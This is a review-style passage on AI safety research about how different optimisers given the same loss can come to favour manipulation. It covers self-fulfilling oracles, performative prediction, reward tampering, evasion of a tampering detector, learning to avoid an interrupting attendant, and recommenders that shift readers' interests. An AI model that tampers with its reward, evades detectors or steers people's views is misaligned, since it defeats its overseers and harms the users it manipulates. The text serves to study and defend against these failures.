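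One experiment tested the scoring idea on 26 fictional companies with base profits from 0 to 25. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and it learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them. Its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones, because each company earned 1.3 times its forecast when the forecast was published. If all 26 companies come up equally often, even a perfectly trained oracle has a mean squared error of about 19 on published forecasts. The experiment illustrates the difference between accuracy on unread forecasts and accuracy on published ones, but it doesn't test the safety claim, because the network had no means of manipulating anyone.

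When people want a warning, they often want to know what would happen if nobody read the prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a prediction of a future danger should ideally be self-negating. If an oracle predicts 10,000 deaths from an epidemic, the prediction is useful if it leads the government to prevent most of them. The paper also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the oracle's planning model, so the operators never have to hide a real answer.

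The original design removes the reward for influencing readers, but the answers still influence them. A forecast of 10,000 deaths may cause a panic although nothing in training favoured panic. The design also depends on several other conditions:

- The automatic scorer must be impossible to manipulate.
- The oracle must have no influence over whether an erasure occurs. With squared error, an erasure never earns more than zero, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would have a reason to do so.
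- Operators must not react to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle might then predict a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer.
- The outcome must be measurable even when the answer stays hidden. An oracle can learn whether a medical treatment works only if doctors test the treatment during erasures.

Erasures also limit how quickly the system can learn. If they happen once in every 100 questions, 1,000 training examples require about 100,000 questions, and the operators never get to use the erased answers.

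Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which chooses from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe, making it hard for the oracle to persuade anyone to release it. But people do read its answers before it receives its score, so it can still choose a stock that will rise because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise against asking questions where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely.

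### Making predictors compete

Another approach is to ask for a separate prediction for each possible response. The hospital would ask for the chance of death with extra care and the chance without it, and then choose. Each prediction is conditional on one of the hospital's options, so the hospital's choice can no longer make an honest prediction false.

The predictor can still influence the hospital's decision, because only the prediction for the chosen action is scored. If the patient has a 20% chance of death with care and a 90% chance without it, honest predictions have an average log loss of 0.50 with care and only 0.33 without it, because the outcome without care is more certain. The predictor therefore gets a lower loss if the hospital withholds care. It can cause this by reporting a 90% chance of death without care and a false 95% chance with it. The false prediction is never scored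 because the hospital doesn't give the care.

Hudson cites a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm that no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee the best choice if there is one predictor and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the designers don't have to build in a judgement about which outcomes are good. This matters in AI safety because it is hard to write down everything that people value.

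Hudson's solution uses two or more predictors and scores each one relative to the others:

score = own accuracy − average accuracy of the other predictors.

Accuracy here is the result of an ordinary scoring rule, such as the negative of log loss, for the action taken. The predictors' scores always add up to zero. If the hospital chooses an action with a more certain outcome, honest predictors all become more accurate by the same amount, and the gain cancels out of their scores.

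Suppose two predictors both report 90% without care and 95% with it. The hospital withholds the care, and both score zero. If one of them instead reports the true figure of 20% with care, the hospital gives the care, because Hudson's main decision rule considers only the most favourable prediction for each action. The honest predictor's expected loss is then 0.50 and the other's is 2.41, so the honest one leads by 1.91. The shared lie is therefore unstable, because either predictor can improve its score by reporting the true figure.

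Hudson proves that under this rule every equilibrium leads to the decision-maker's preferred action. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no predictor can improve its score by changing only its own report. Hudson also proves that, with symmetric scoring, only zero-sum rules of this general form can achieve this result, so developers are unlikely to achieve it by accident. The proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities.

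The experiments used an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker had random preferences and usually chose actions with high expected value. Hudson deliberately let the training gradient pass through the predictions' effect on the decision, which gave the models a direct incentive to manipulate that decision.

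Hudson trained one group of models with no protection. In a second group, each model competed against an exact copy of itself. In a third, each competed against a slightly different version of itself, made using dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units.

The unprotected models became the most accurate at predicting the decision-maker's chosen actions, because they steered it towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With either kind of competition, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results kept rising.

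In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between slightly different versions reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the incentive for it, but the advantage over competition between exact copies was not statistically significant. The explanations for the improvement are speculative. Hudson's 2024 preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules* suggested that the decision-maker was trying a wider range of actions, while the published version suggests that small disagreements give the more accurate predictor an incentive to get an action chosen. Nobody has shown that the effect carries over from this small world to real data.

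Competition removes the reward for steering the decision-maker between the listed actions, but a predictor can still influence how the decision-maker carries out each action. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for predictions about several restaurants but not about individual dishes. A predictor could forecast that the diner won't enjoy the meal, so that the diner orders something cheap and the forecast comes true. Listing more detailed options reduces the problem, and Hudson shows that repeatedly halving the list keeps the number of comparisons manageable, with only ten needed for 1,024 options.

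The list also has to cover everyone's reactions to the prediction. If the hospital publishes its forecasts and frightened patients stay at home, that also changes the death rate, but neither "extra care" nor "no extra care" describes what those patients did.

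## Why two optimisers given the same objective can behave differently

Kosoy's learner drifted towards predicting bank failures without comparing the results of different forecasts. A procedure that did compare them would have reached the same answer in her example, because a forecast of failure always came true. In other cases the two procedures settle on different forecasts, although both use the same loss.

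Two optimisers given the same objective can behave differently because they can respond to different effects of the parameters on the score. Changing a parameter changes the model's answers. It may also change what people do when they hear those answers, what the next batch of data looks like, or what the computer records as the score. Every optimiser responds to better and worse answers, but optimisers vary in how much they respond to the other effects.

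### A forecast that is wrong on purpose

Suppose a forecaster announces each week how many thousand litres of petrol above normal a town will buy. The forecast, t, cannot be below 0. A higher forecast sends more people to fill up early, which makes demand higher and more erratic, so the outcome has a mean of 1 + t/2 and a variance of t. The training objective is the squared error.

One engineer retrains the forecaster on fresh data every few months. The best forecast for a fixed batch of outcomes is their mean, so each retraining replaces the forecast t with 1 + t/2. Starting from 0, the forecast moves to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. At t = 2 the forecast is right on average, and the expected loss is the remaining variance of 2.

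Another engineer announces each of many forecasts for a long time and keeps the one with the lowest average loss. The expected loss after an announcement is the squared gap between the forecast and the mean, plus the variance:

(1 − t/2)² + t = 1 + t²/4.

This is lowest at t = 0, where it equals 1. The winning forecaster announces 0 every week and the town buys 1 every week, so the forecast is always wrong. It wins because its steady error of 1 is smaller than the error from the erratic demand that an honest forecast would cause.

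Each retraining raises the loss after deployment, from 1 to 1.25 to 1.56 and eventually to 2, even though it lowers the loss on the batch it uses. This happens because retraining ignores the forecast's effect on demand. At t = 1, demand averages 1.5. If gradient descent treats the data as fixed, the gradient is 2 × (1 − 1.5) = −1, so it raises the forecast. Including the forecast's effect on demand adds 1.5 to the gradient, which makes it +0.5, so the forecast should fall. The two gradients have opposite signs for every forecast between 0 and 2.

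One could reasonably say that the engineers have different objectives, since one minimises the loss on the data in hand and the other minimises the loss after deployment. But nobody could learn this from the loss function, which is the squared error in both cases. The procedures differ in how they collect and use their data. To argue that a system has a safe target, one therefore needs to know more than its loss function.

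### Stable and optimal predictions

Statisticians have a precise vocabulary for this. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it aims to predict. They distinguish two kinds of solution:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that arise when this one is in use. Retraining it returns the same model.
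- A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest expected loss when one scores every model on the data that arise from its own use.

The stable petrol forecast is 2 and the optimal one is 0. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With one choice of numbers, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 75%, which is also the true chance once the forecast is announced. The optimal forecast is about 83%, although the true chance is then only 77%. Raising the forecast from 75% to 83% makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict, which lowers the expected squared error from 0.188 to 0.183.

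They also proved that retraining converges under certain conditions. Let ε be the most that the data can shift per unit change in the parameters, measured by how far probability must move to turn the old distribution into the new one. Let γ be the least curvature of the loss, and β a bound on how fast its gradient changes as the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ, so when ε is below γ/β, the distance keeps shrinking and retraining converges to a single stable model. Without such a condition, retraining may never converge. For the hospital's patients, it would alternate between predictions of 20% and 90% forever.

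Taking one gradient step on each new batch, instead of retraining fully, also leads to the stable model, under a somewhat stricter condition. So switching the petrol forecaster to small, frequent updates on live data would not be enough for it to learn the advantage of announcing 0, because each update would still treat the latest demand as something the forecast had not caused.

If people react only weakly to predictions, the difference between stable and optimal models may hardly matter. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two lie within a distance of 2Lε/γ of each other, where L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that this bound is often too loose to be useful, and they construct a case in which the stable model is the worst one available. In a version with simple numbers, the model has one parameter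 p between −10 and 10, the data consist of the single value z = 0.75p, and the loss is p²/2 − pz. For a fixed z the best p is z, so each retraining multiplies p by 0.75, and p converges to 0. But the loss after deployment is −p²/4, which is highest at p = 0 and falls to its minimum of −25 at p = −10 and p = 10.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a learner has to anticipate its own effects to reach the optimum. It can try models out and compare their losses, but this is usually slow. A faster method, where it applies, is to estimate how the data respond to the model and then optimise against that estimate.

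Treating the optimum as the goal makes sense for a company that loses money when its predictions are wrong. But somebody worried about manipulation might prefer the retrained petrol forecaster, despite its higher loss, to one that misinforms the town to keep demand steady. A stable solution can still be harmful, though, since always predicting bank failure is stable for Kosoy's learner.

The convergence theorems also cover only well-behaved losses. A recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), gives the same condition for convergence and notes that repeated retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of the assumptions fails. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its parameters, so the theorems don't cover it. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes that the data depend on the network's predictions instead of directly on its parameters,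 but it still uses repeated retraining to look for a stable model.

### Who gets the credit

Trial and error doesn't always find the manipulative solutions that gradient descent misses. In the petrol example, suppose the second engineer tests ten forecasters at once to save time. She publishes only one forecast each week, but scores all ten against the same demand. If the published forecast is 0, demand is exactly 1. A rival that privately predicted 1 has no loss, so it replaces the published forecaster. Publishing its forecast of 1 then raises average demand to 1.5, which favours a rival that predicts 1.5, and the search moves towards 2, just as retraining does.

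The forecaster that announced 0 made demand easier to predict, but this helped all its rivals equally. Trial and error can favour candidates for their effects on the world only if it scores each one in the world it has affected.

Demski described the general pattern in *Partial Agency*, a post written shortly before his Predict-O-Matic story. A system has partial agency if it optimises its score through some channels of influence and ignores others. He found this puzzling because one might expect any selection process to reward whatever raises the score, through any channel. He tentatively suggested that learning tends to produce partial agency by default because it repeats similar tasks and assigns credit within each one.

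Suppose a model answers two questions in a row. An honest answer to the first has a loss of 0.1 and leaves the second question hard, with a loss of 0.7. A slanted answer to the first has a loss of 0.3 but influences events so that the second question becomes easy, with a loss of 0.1. Slanting halves the total loss, from 0.8 to 0.4, yet ordinary supervised learning discourages it. The update after the first question penalises the slant for the extra 0.2, and the update after the second strengthens whatever parts of the network produced the easy answer, whether or not they contributed to the slant. A reinforcement learner that adds up its rewards over both questions would credit the first answer with the whole reduction in total loss.

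Demski acknowledged that a network could still learn the slant by chance, if the same parts both produced it and exploited it. He considered this fragile, because other parts could exploit the easy question without giving anything up to produce the slant, and would gradually replace the parts that did.

A commenter offered a simpler explanation for partial agency, which is that learning algorithms usually treat their data points as independent samples and so cannot represent how one answer affects the next question. In reinforcement learning, each data point is an episode, so the algorithm ignores effects on later episodes.

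Demski agreed at first, but then gave a counterexample. Solomonoff induction is an idealised Bayesian method that weighs every computable hypothesis and doesn't assume independence. It scores each hypothesis by how well it predicted, regardless of how much influence it had over the predictions at the time. Suppose a hypothesis that slants every first answer has nine times the weight of one that never does, and the slant works because the heavier hypothesis dominates the predictions. Both benefit from the easy second questions, but the unslanted hypothesis loses 0.2 less on each pair. Its relative weight therefore grows by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22, per pair. After 11 pairs it overtakes the slanting hypothesis, which eventually has too little weight to influence events.

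This seems to show that independence is one reason a learner may ignore an effect, but that the way it assigns credit can be enough on its own. The commenter replied that independence had only been a particularly clean example. He still doubted that such restrictions would be useful in powerful systems, because he expected them either to handicap the system too much or not to work. Demski's claim covered only what training encourages as long as "the rules of the game remain intact".

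Wei Dai raised a case in which the rules don't remain intact. A model might corrupt the stored answer to the question it is working on, or the memory that holds its loss. A learner that optimises only for the present question could still do this, because it doesn't involve doing worse on one question to do better on another. Demski agreed that his own argument did not exclude this.

### The loss as written and the loss as recorded

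Training software calculates the loss from a formula, f, and the computer stores the result as a number, F. F normally equals the value of f, but a hardware fault or deliberate tampering can make them differ. In one known fault, called row hammer, a program reads one row of memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in a neighbouring row. A model whose calculations happened to trigger row hammer might change its own recorded loss.

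Backpropagation arguably gives some protection here that trial and error does not. It calculates how the formula f changes with each parameter, and the formula doesn't include row hammer, so the gradient doesn't either. Trial and error changes the parameters and uses the recorded result, so it follows F, including every fault that affects it.

Suppose a model has one parameter w and an intended loss of 1 + (w − 3)², but a fault records the loss as 0 whenever w is above 5. Trial and error compares w = 3, with a recorded loss of 1, and w = 5.1, with a recorded loss of 0, and keeps 5.1, although its intended loss is 5.41. If backpropagation starts at 5.1, it calculates a gradient of 4.2 from the formula for the intended loss. A step of one tenth of that gradient lowers w to 4.68, which is outside the faulty region and closer to 3.

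The important difference is whether a procedure reruns the program, even if it also calculates a gradient. For example, a procedure can estimate a gradient by nudging each parameter and running the program again. Around w = 5, the recorded loss drops suddenly from 5 to 0 because of the fault, so this method registers a very steep but false improvement.

The protection has limits. A fault could also damage the gradient calculation and push the parameters anywhere, although backpropagation would not then search for more reliable versions of the fault. Engineers often save the version of a model with the lowest recorded loss, and this selection is a simple outer loop that follows F. Backpropagation also doesn't search for ways to change the stored answers, but if they change for any reason, as the demand for petrol does, it fits the new ones.

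Reinforcement learning is a good test of the argument, because it also uses backpropagation. In the basic method, called policy gradient, the agent chooses an action a with probability π(a), receives a recorded reward R(a), and changes its parameters by an amount proportional to

R(a) × ∇ log π(a).

The second factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and backpropagation calculates it exactly. The reward is simply a number from outside. Averaged over the agent's choices, the update is

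Σ π(a) R(a) ∇ log π(a) = Σ R(a) ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) R(a),

because π(a) times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of π(a) itself. The result is the gradient of the average recorded reward. If an action raises the reward by tampering with the machine that records it, the average update makes that action more likely, just as it would if the agent had earned the reward honestly.

The petrol forecaster would also behave differently under this method. Suppose it varies its forecast slightly around 1, and its reward is the negative of the loss. The average loss is 1.20 in weeks when it forecasts 0.9 and 1.30 in weeks when it forecasts 1.1. The updates therefore lower the forecast until it reaches 0. So the protection depends on differentiating the loss formula with the right answers held constant, and an algorithm can use backpropagation without doing this.

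### Feedback on an action that the agent did not take

Even when a reinforcement learner's score can be corrupted, the learner can avoid tampering with it if its update rule is designed to prevent this. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) studies an agent that asks a user to score its actions. This score, called *approval*, is meant to cover all of an action's consequences, so the agent only has to maximise the score of its present action. Any score may be corrupted before it reaches the agent.

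An algorithm's incentives can be defined by what it does to the agent's policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An algorithm has a *convergence incentive* for a policy if training converges to it, and the incentive is aligned if that policy earns the highest true approval in every state. *Update incentives* concern single training steps, and they are aligned if the average update never lowers true approval in any state. An algorithm could meet one definition without the other, for instance by improving on average at each step without ever converging.

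*Decoupled approval* draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one and asks the user to score the other, and the update uses only that score.

The effect is easy to derive in a small example from Uesato and colleagues. An agent can work, which has a true approval of 1, or tamper, which has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next recorded score. Let p be the probability of tampering, and let the agent's only parameter be the log-odds of tampering. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p for tampering and −p for working.

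If the agent asks about the action it takes, the recorded scores are 10 for tampering and 1 for working. The average update is

p × 10 × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 1 × (−p) = 9p(1 − p),

which is positive, so tampering becomes more likely. With decoupled approval, the agent tampers with probability p whichever action it asks about, which adds 10p to the average score in both cases. The average update is now

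p × 10p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (1 + 10p) × (−p) = −p(1 − p).

The user's judgements and the way tampering distorts them are the same in both calculations, so the corruption cancels out, and tampering becomes less likely for every p between 0 and 1.

Decoupling can fail for a subtler reason in Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. The action taken and the action asked about both come from a policy that changes during training. Suppose the agent spends half its time in a phase where it tampers with probability 0.9 and half in a phase where that probability is 0.1. Tampering adds an average of 9 to the scores in the first phase and 1 in the second. Nine in ten questions about tampering come from the first phase, so their average score is 8.2, while nine in ten questions about working come from the second, so their average is 2.8. Tampering therefore looks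 far better, although working has the higher average score within each phase.

Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making an update larger when the agent was less likely to ask the question. Both phases then count equally for both actions, and the averages become 5 for tampering and 6 for working. They tested the correction in 100 runs of the small case with random starting estimates. The estimates favoured working more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs with the correction and in 15% of runs without it. This never happened when the agent asked only about its own actions. The corrected and uncorrected algorithms use the same feedback and differ only in the size of their updates. The researchers therefore argue that one must work out what an algorithm optimises from its update rule instead of assuming that it maximises the expected score.

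They also ran larger tests in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The program stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. An episode counts as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average return from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
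| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning with the correction | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

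The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain from the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so 6% is a reasonable baseline for accidents. Decoupled policy gradient matched this rate. However, most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval and short-sightedness. An agent that maximises only its present approval has no reason to seek out the blocks, and the approval agents without decoupling tampered only when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples.

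The detector shows how changing the training objective can fail where changing the update rule succeeds. It caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. But the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results are averages over only two training runs per method. The approval scores came from a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, and a human supervisor would often be less reliable. The guarantee also assumes that tampering shifts all scores in a given state by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, since some actions could specifically raise their own scores. For example, an assistant might flatter its user until the user approves of flattery.

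In the small case, suppose tampering adds 10 only when the question is about tampering. The average update becomes p(1 − p)(10p − 1), which discourages tampering when p is below 0.1 and encourages it above that. So decoupling would still help an agent that rarely tampered to begin with, which fits the researchers' suspicion that it can work even where their assumption fails.

### Learning from interruptions

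People sometimes change an agent's action instead of its score, for instance by pressing a stop button. Whether the agent learns to avoid the people with the button can depend on a single term in its update rule.

Suppose a delivery robot can go through a yard, which earns a reward of 6, or along a corridor to a door. Going through the door earns 10, and turning back earns 0. An attendant stands by the door and makes the robot turn back half the time. There are two standard ways to estimate the value of entering the corridor:

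- Q-learning uses the value of the *best* action available at the door.
- Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the value of the action that the robot *takes* at the door.

Both algorithms learn that going through the door is worth 10 and turning back is worth 0. Q-learning therefore values the corridor at 10 and keeps using it, however often the attendant intervenes. Sarsa values the corridor at half of 10 plus half of 0, which is 5, so it learns to take the yard. The robot using Sarsa has learned to avoid the attendant, even though the reward has no term for her.

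Roughly, a learner is *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't stop it from learning the behaviour that would be best without them. Q-learning has this property here, but Sarsa doesn't. A policy-gradient learner that credits each choice with the total reward that follows would also compare 5 with 6 and take the yard. An evolutionary search that ranks robots by their total reward would do the same.

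Because Q-learning ignores the interruptions, its robot earns an average of 5 with the attendant present when it could earn 6. Sarsa's behaviour would be sensible if a faulty door, rather than a person, were turning the robot back. Neither update rule distinguishes a legitimate interruption from an ordinary obstacle, so an engineer who wants the robot to ignore the first and learn from the second has to build in the distinction.

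The indifference also depends on how the robot records what happened. The calculation assumes that when the attendant intervenes, the robot logs "turned back". If it instead logs the action it had chosen, "went through the door", its records show that action earning 10 half the time and nothing the other half, so Q-learning values it at 5. The corridor is then worth 5 as well, and the Q-learning robot also takes the yard.

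## Experiments that keep the objective and change the optimiser

A calculation can show that an update rule favours a behaviour, but a real learner may never find that behaviour, or may reach it by a route the calculation left out. A more direct test is to train the same model on the same loss or reward with different optimisers and compare the results. Krueger and colleagues did this in 2020 with two deliberately tiny problems. They call these problems unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on individual pieces of code.

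### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

In the reinforcement learning test, an agent chooses in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Its reward depends on this choice and on its own previous one:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward by 0.5 in the present round and lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5.

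The training objective is the present round's reward alone, so the agent is supposed to defect. Krueger and colleagues count cooperation as a failure because a cooperating agent gives up some present reward to improve its later conditions. This is harmless in the game, but a news recommender could make the same kind of trade by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

The agent couldn't see its previous action, and its only parameter set the probability of defecting. The base learner, a basic policy-gradient method called REINFORCE, credited each action only with the reward from the same round. On its own, it almost never learned to cooperate. The researchers then added population-based training as an outer loop, with populations of 10, 100 or 1,000 learners, and ranked the learners by their reward in the last round of each interval. With large populations and short intervals, the learners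 often learned to cooperate, although the reward had not changed.

The other unit test uses supervised learning. A model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, and its loss is the squared error, so the best predictions for the current round are both 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected loss but removes the other number's variance from the next round's, so it lowers the total expected loss over two rounds whenever that variance is above 0.25. Gradient descent alone passed this test too, but adding population-based training again led to frequent failures.

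### Two ways for an outer loop to reward cooperation

Population-based training produced cooperation even when the interval was a single round, so that the outer loop used only the latest reward. This is evidence against the idea that cooperation arises because an outer loop evaluates a learner over a longer period.

In an example based on one by Krueger and colleagues, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One of them switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over a cooperator. In the next round, the new defector earns 0.5 because the last action in its own copy of the game was cooperation, while the original defector earns −0.5. The outer loop overwrites the original with the new one, which changes nothing since both defect. In the round after that, both have already defected in their own copies of the game, so they earn −0.5, while the three cooperators still earn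 0. The outer loop then starts replacing defectors with cooperators, and two rounds later no defectors are left.

Each learner stays in its own copy of the game, so its previous action was usually the same as its current one. A cooperator therefore tends to face good conditions that it created itself, and ranking learners by a single round's reward is enough to favour it.

To separate this effect from that of the longer period, the researchers replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE learner as the outer loop. This learner maximised total reward over each interval and produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round. A longer period can therefore be enough to produce cooperation, but population-based training can also produce it in another way.

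A third experiment had no outer loop. It used Q-learning that ignored future rewards, and the agent chose at random 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs the agent cooperated in most rounds, and this behaviour persisted when the researchers extended the experiment from 3,000 rounds to 50,000.

The table of rewards suggests how this happens. While the agent mostly cooperates, an occasional random defection earns 0.5, which makes defecting look attractive. When the agent switches to defecting, every defection after the first earns −0.5, and the estimated value of defecting falls until cooperating looks better again. In the runs that failed, the estimates for defecting and cooperating stayed close, at around −0.07. In the other runs, the agent settled on defecting, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

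These failures occurred only from contrived starting conditions. The researchers gave the agent an invented memory of defecting after a defection, and fixed the first round so that it followed cooperation. Without such conditions, the agent always learned to defect. The result shows that a simple learner can fail the test, but not that it would fail often.

### Moving learners between environments

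Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy, *context swapping*, that leaves the reward and the outer loop unchanged. It runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves each learner to the next copy after every round, so at time t, learner i acts in copy (i + t) mod N.

When a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. In the five-learner example, a lone defector would arrive every round in a game where another learner had just cooperated, so it would keep earning 0.5, while the cooperator that arrived after it would earn −1. Defection would therefore spread, which is what the training objective is meant to produce. The number of learners has to exceed the number of rounds between the outer loop's rankings. Otherwise, a learner would return to a copy it had already influenced before it was next ranked.

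Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level of the base learners in both unit tests, and none of the Q-learning runs ended with agents mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping is also the best-controlled comparison of the set. Adding an outer loop changes several things at once, including how much of the population's experience each surviving learner inherits. Context swapping keeps the population, selection and reward the same, and breaks only the link between a learner and the conditions it created. Cooperation then mostly disappears, so greater optimisation power alone can't explain the cooperation seen without swapping.

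### The news recommender

To see whether the unit test results apply to a less artificial task, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender was a neural network with 100 hidden units, trained by gradient descent to predict which article a reader would click. As it ran, readers who liked the top article visited more often, and all readers became more interested in the topics they saw. Visiting habits changed at a rate of 0.03 and interests at 0.003.

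In each trial, 20 recommenders ran in parallel, each with its own readers. The researchers ran 20 trials in which the outer loop copied the most accurate recommenders over the least accurate every ten steps, and 20 trials without copying. This version of population-based training didn't adjust the learning rate or any other setting. Both sets of trials used matching random seeds and the same initial readers.

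With the outer loop, the recommenders became accurate sooner. The mix of readers and their interests changed faster, and their interests also changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a site typically had only one type of reader left.

Faster learning could explain some of the faster change, because a recommender that shows people what they like will also change them more. The researchers therefore compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above about 60% accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop had caused more change, which suggests that selection favoured influence over the readers as well as good predictions. Below 60% they had caused less, possibly because they reached a given accuracy earlier, when their readers had had less time to change.

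Both conditions used the same number of learners, the same network and the same gradient steps, so the comparison of optimisers is reasonably fair, though it took place in an invented world. The pattern held across several settings, as long as the reader types started out about equally common and visiting habits changed faster than interests.

Context swapping didn't help in this experiment. Without the outer loop, it mainly slowed learning. With the outer loop, readers changed about as much as they did without swapping. The sites become less alike as they run, so a recommender that suits one site's readers may be wrong for the next site's. Context swapping works when the environments are interchangeable, which is seldom true of real audiences.

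### Changing the score that the outer loop uses

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, used the same simulated news site and changed the objective instead. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing it. People's preferences are an example. Their *path-specific objective* gives an agent credit for the effects of its actions except those that pass through the delicate part.

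They illustrate this with an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary reward maximiser pushes the person and collects 10. With the path-specific objective, the agent evaluates each plan as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing then brings no benefit, so the agent takes the long route.

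The objective doesn't forbid the push. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short route, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

In the recommender, readers' interests were the delicate part, while the researchers regarded winning loyal readers through good service as legitimate. They changed only the score by which population-based training chose which recommenders to copy. Instead of counting how well a recommender did with the readers it had influenced, they calculated how well it would have done if their interests had developed without it. They tried three ways of estimating this:

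- freezing the interests at their starting values
- simulating how they would have changed under random recommendations
- assuming that each reader's favourite topic became slightly more of a favourite at every step

All three reduced the change in interests over 2,000 steps by similar amounts, averaged over 100 random seeds. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Since the optimiser and the amount of training stayed nearly the same, the improvement came from the new score.

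But interests still changed a good deal. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because people in this simulation become more interested in anything they see. Accurate recommenders cause more drift because they show the same topics repeatedly. Context swapping reduced drift early on, when it slowed learning, but eventually increased it by making the recommenders more accurate.

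Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that behaviour without that incentive is unlikely to damage it. In their example, the content that most interests a reader also radicalises him, and a recommender might show it to him without any incentive to change his views. This limits remedies that alter the optimiser just as much as those that alter the objective, because in both cases the damage comes from doing the intended task well.

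The new score is also hard to calculate in practice, because it depends on how people's interests would have developed under other recommendations. A simulation can show this, but for effects that unfold over several steps, experiments on real readers can't in general reveal it without further assumptions.

### Atari agents and the people who programmed them

A larger comparison of reinforcement learning algorithms shows how easily one can mistake other differences for the effect of an optimiser. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, wrote 43 safety properties for Atari video games, such as not losing a life, or not letting the gun overheat in the shooting game Assault. They ran agents that others had already trained, each from 30 slightly different starting points. An agent satisfied a property only if it never violated that property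 in the 30 runs.

The study tested seven sets of agents on 43 properties each, and the agents passed 72 of the 301 checks. All seven sets failed the same 24 properties, and only four properties held for every set. IQN, an algorithm that estimates the whole range of possible future scores instead of just the average, had the most safe runs.

The experiment can't establish that IQN is a safer optimiser. The seven sets came from five named algorithms and include two separate implementations of DQN, the standard form of Q-learning with a neural network, which behaved noticeably differently. If two implementations of the same algorithm can produce different behaviour, a difference between two algorithms may also come from their implementations. The researchers also didn't train the agents themselves, so they couldn't control the training compute or the amount of exploration.

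Safety correlated with the game score at 0.69, as expected, since many of the safety properties, such as staying alive, also help to win. A stronger optimiser can therefore look safer only because it plays better.

The most effective change was a program that looked five steps ahead in the game and blocked any action that led unavoidably to a violation, with no change to training. With it, DQN and IQN satisfied all the properties that depended only on very recent actions, including the one about overheating. But 26 properties for DQN and 21 for IQN were violated in every run, with or without the program. Some mistakes happen long before their effects appear. In Bowling, for instance, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw.

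### Evolution strategies for language models

Until recently, researchers assumed that evolutionary search couldn't train models with billions of parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed that it could fine-tune language models, so researchers could compare it with reinforcement learning using the same reward.

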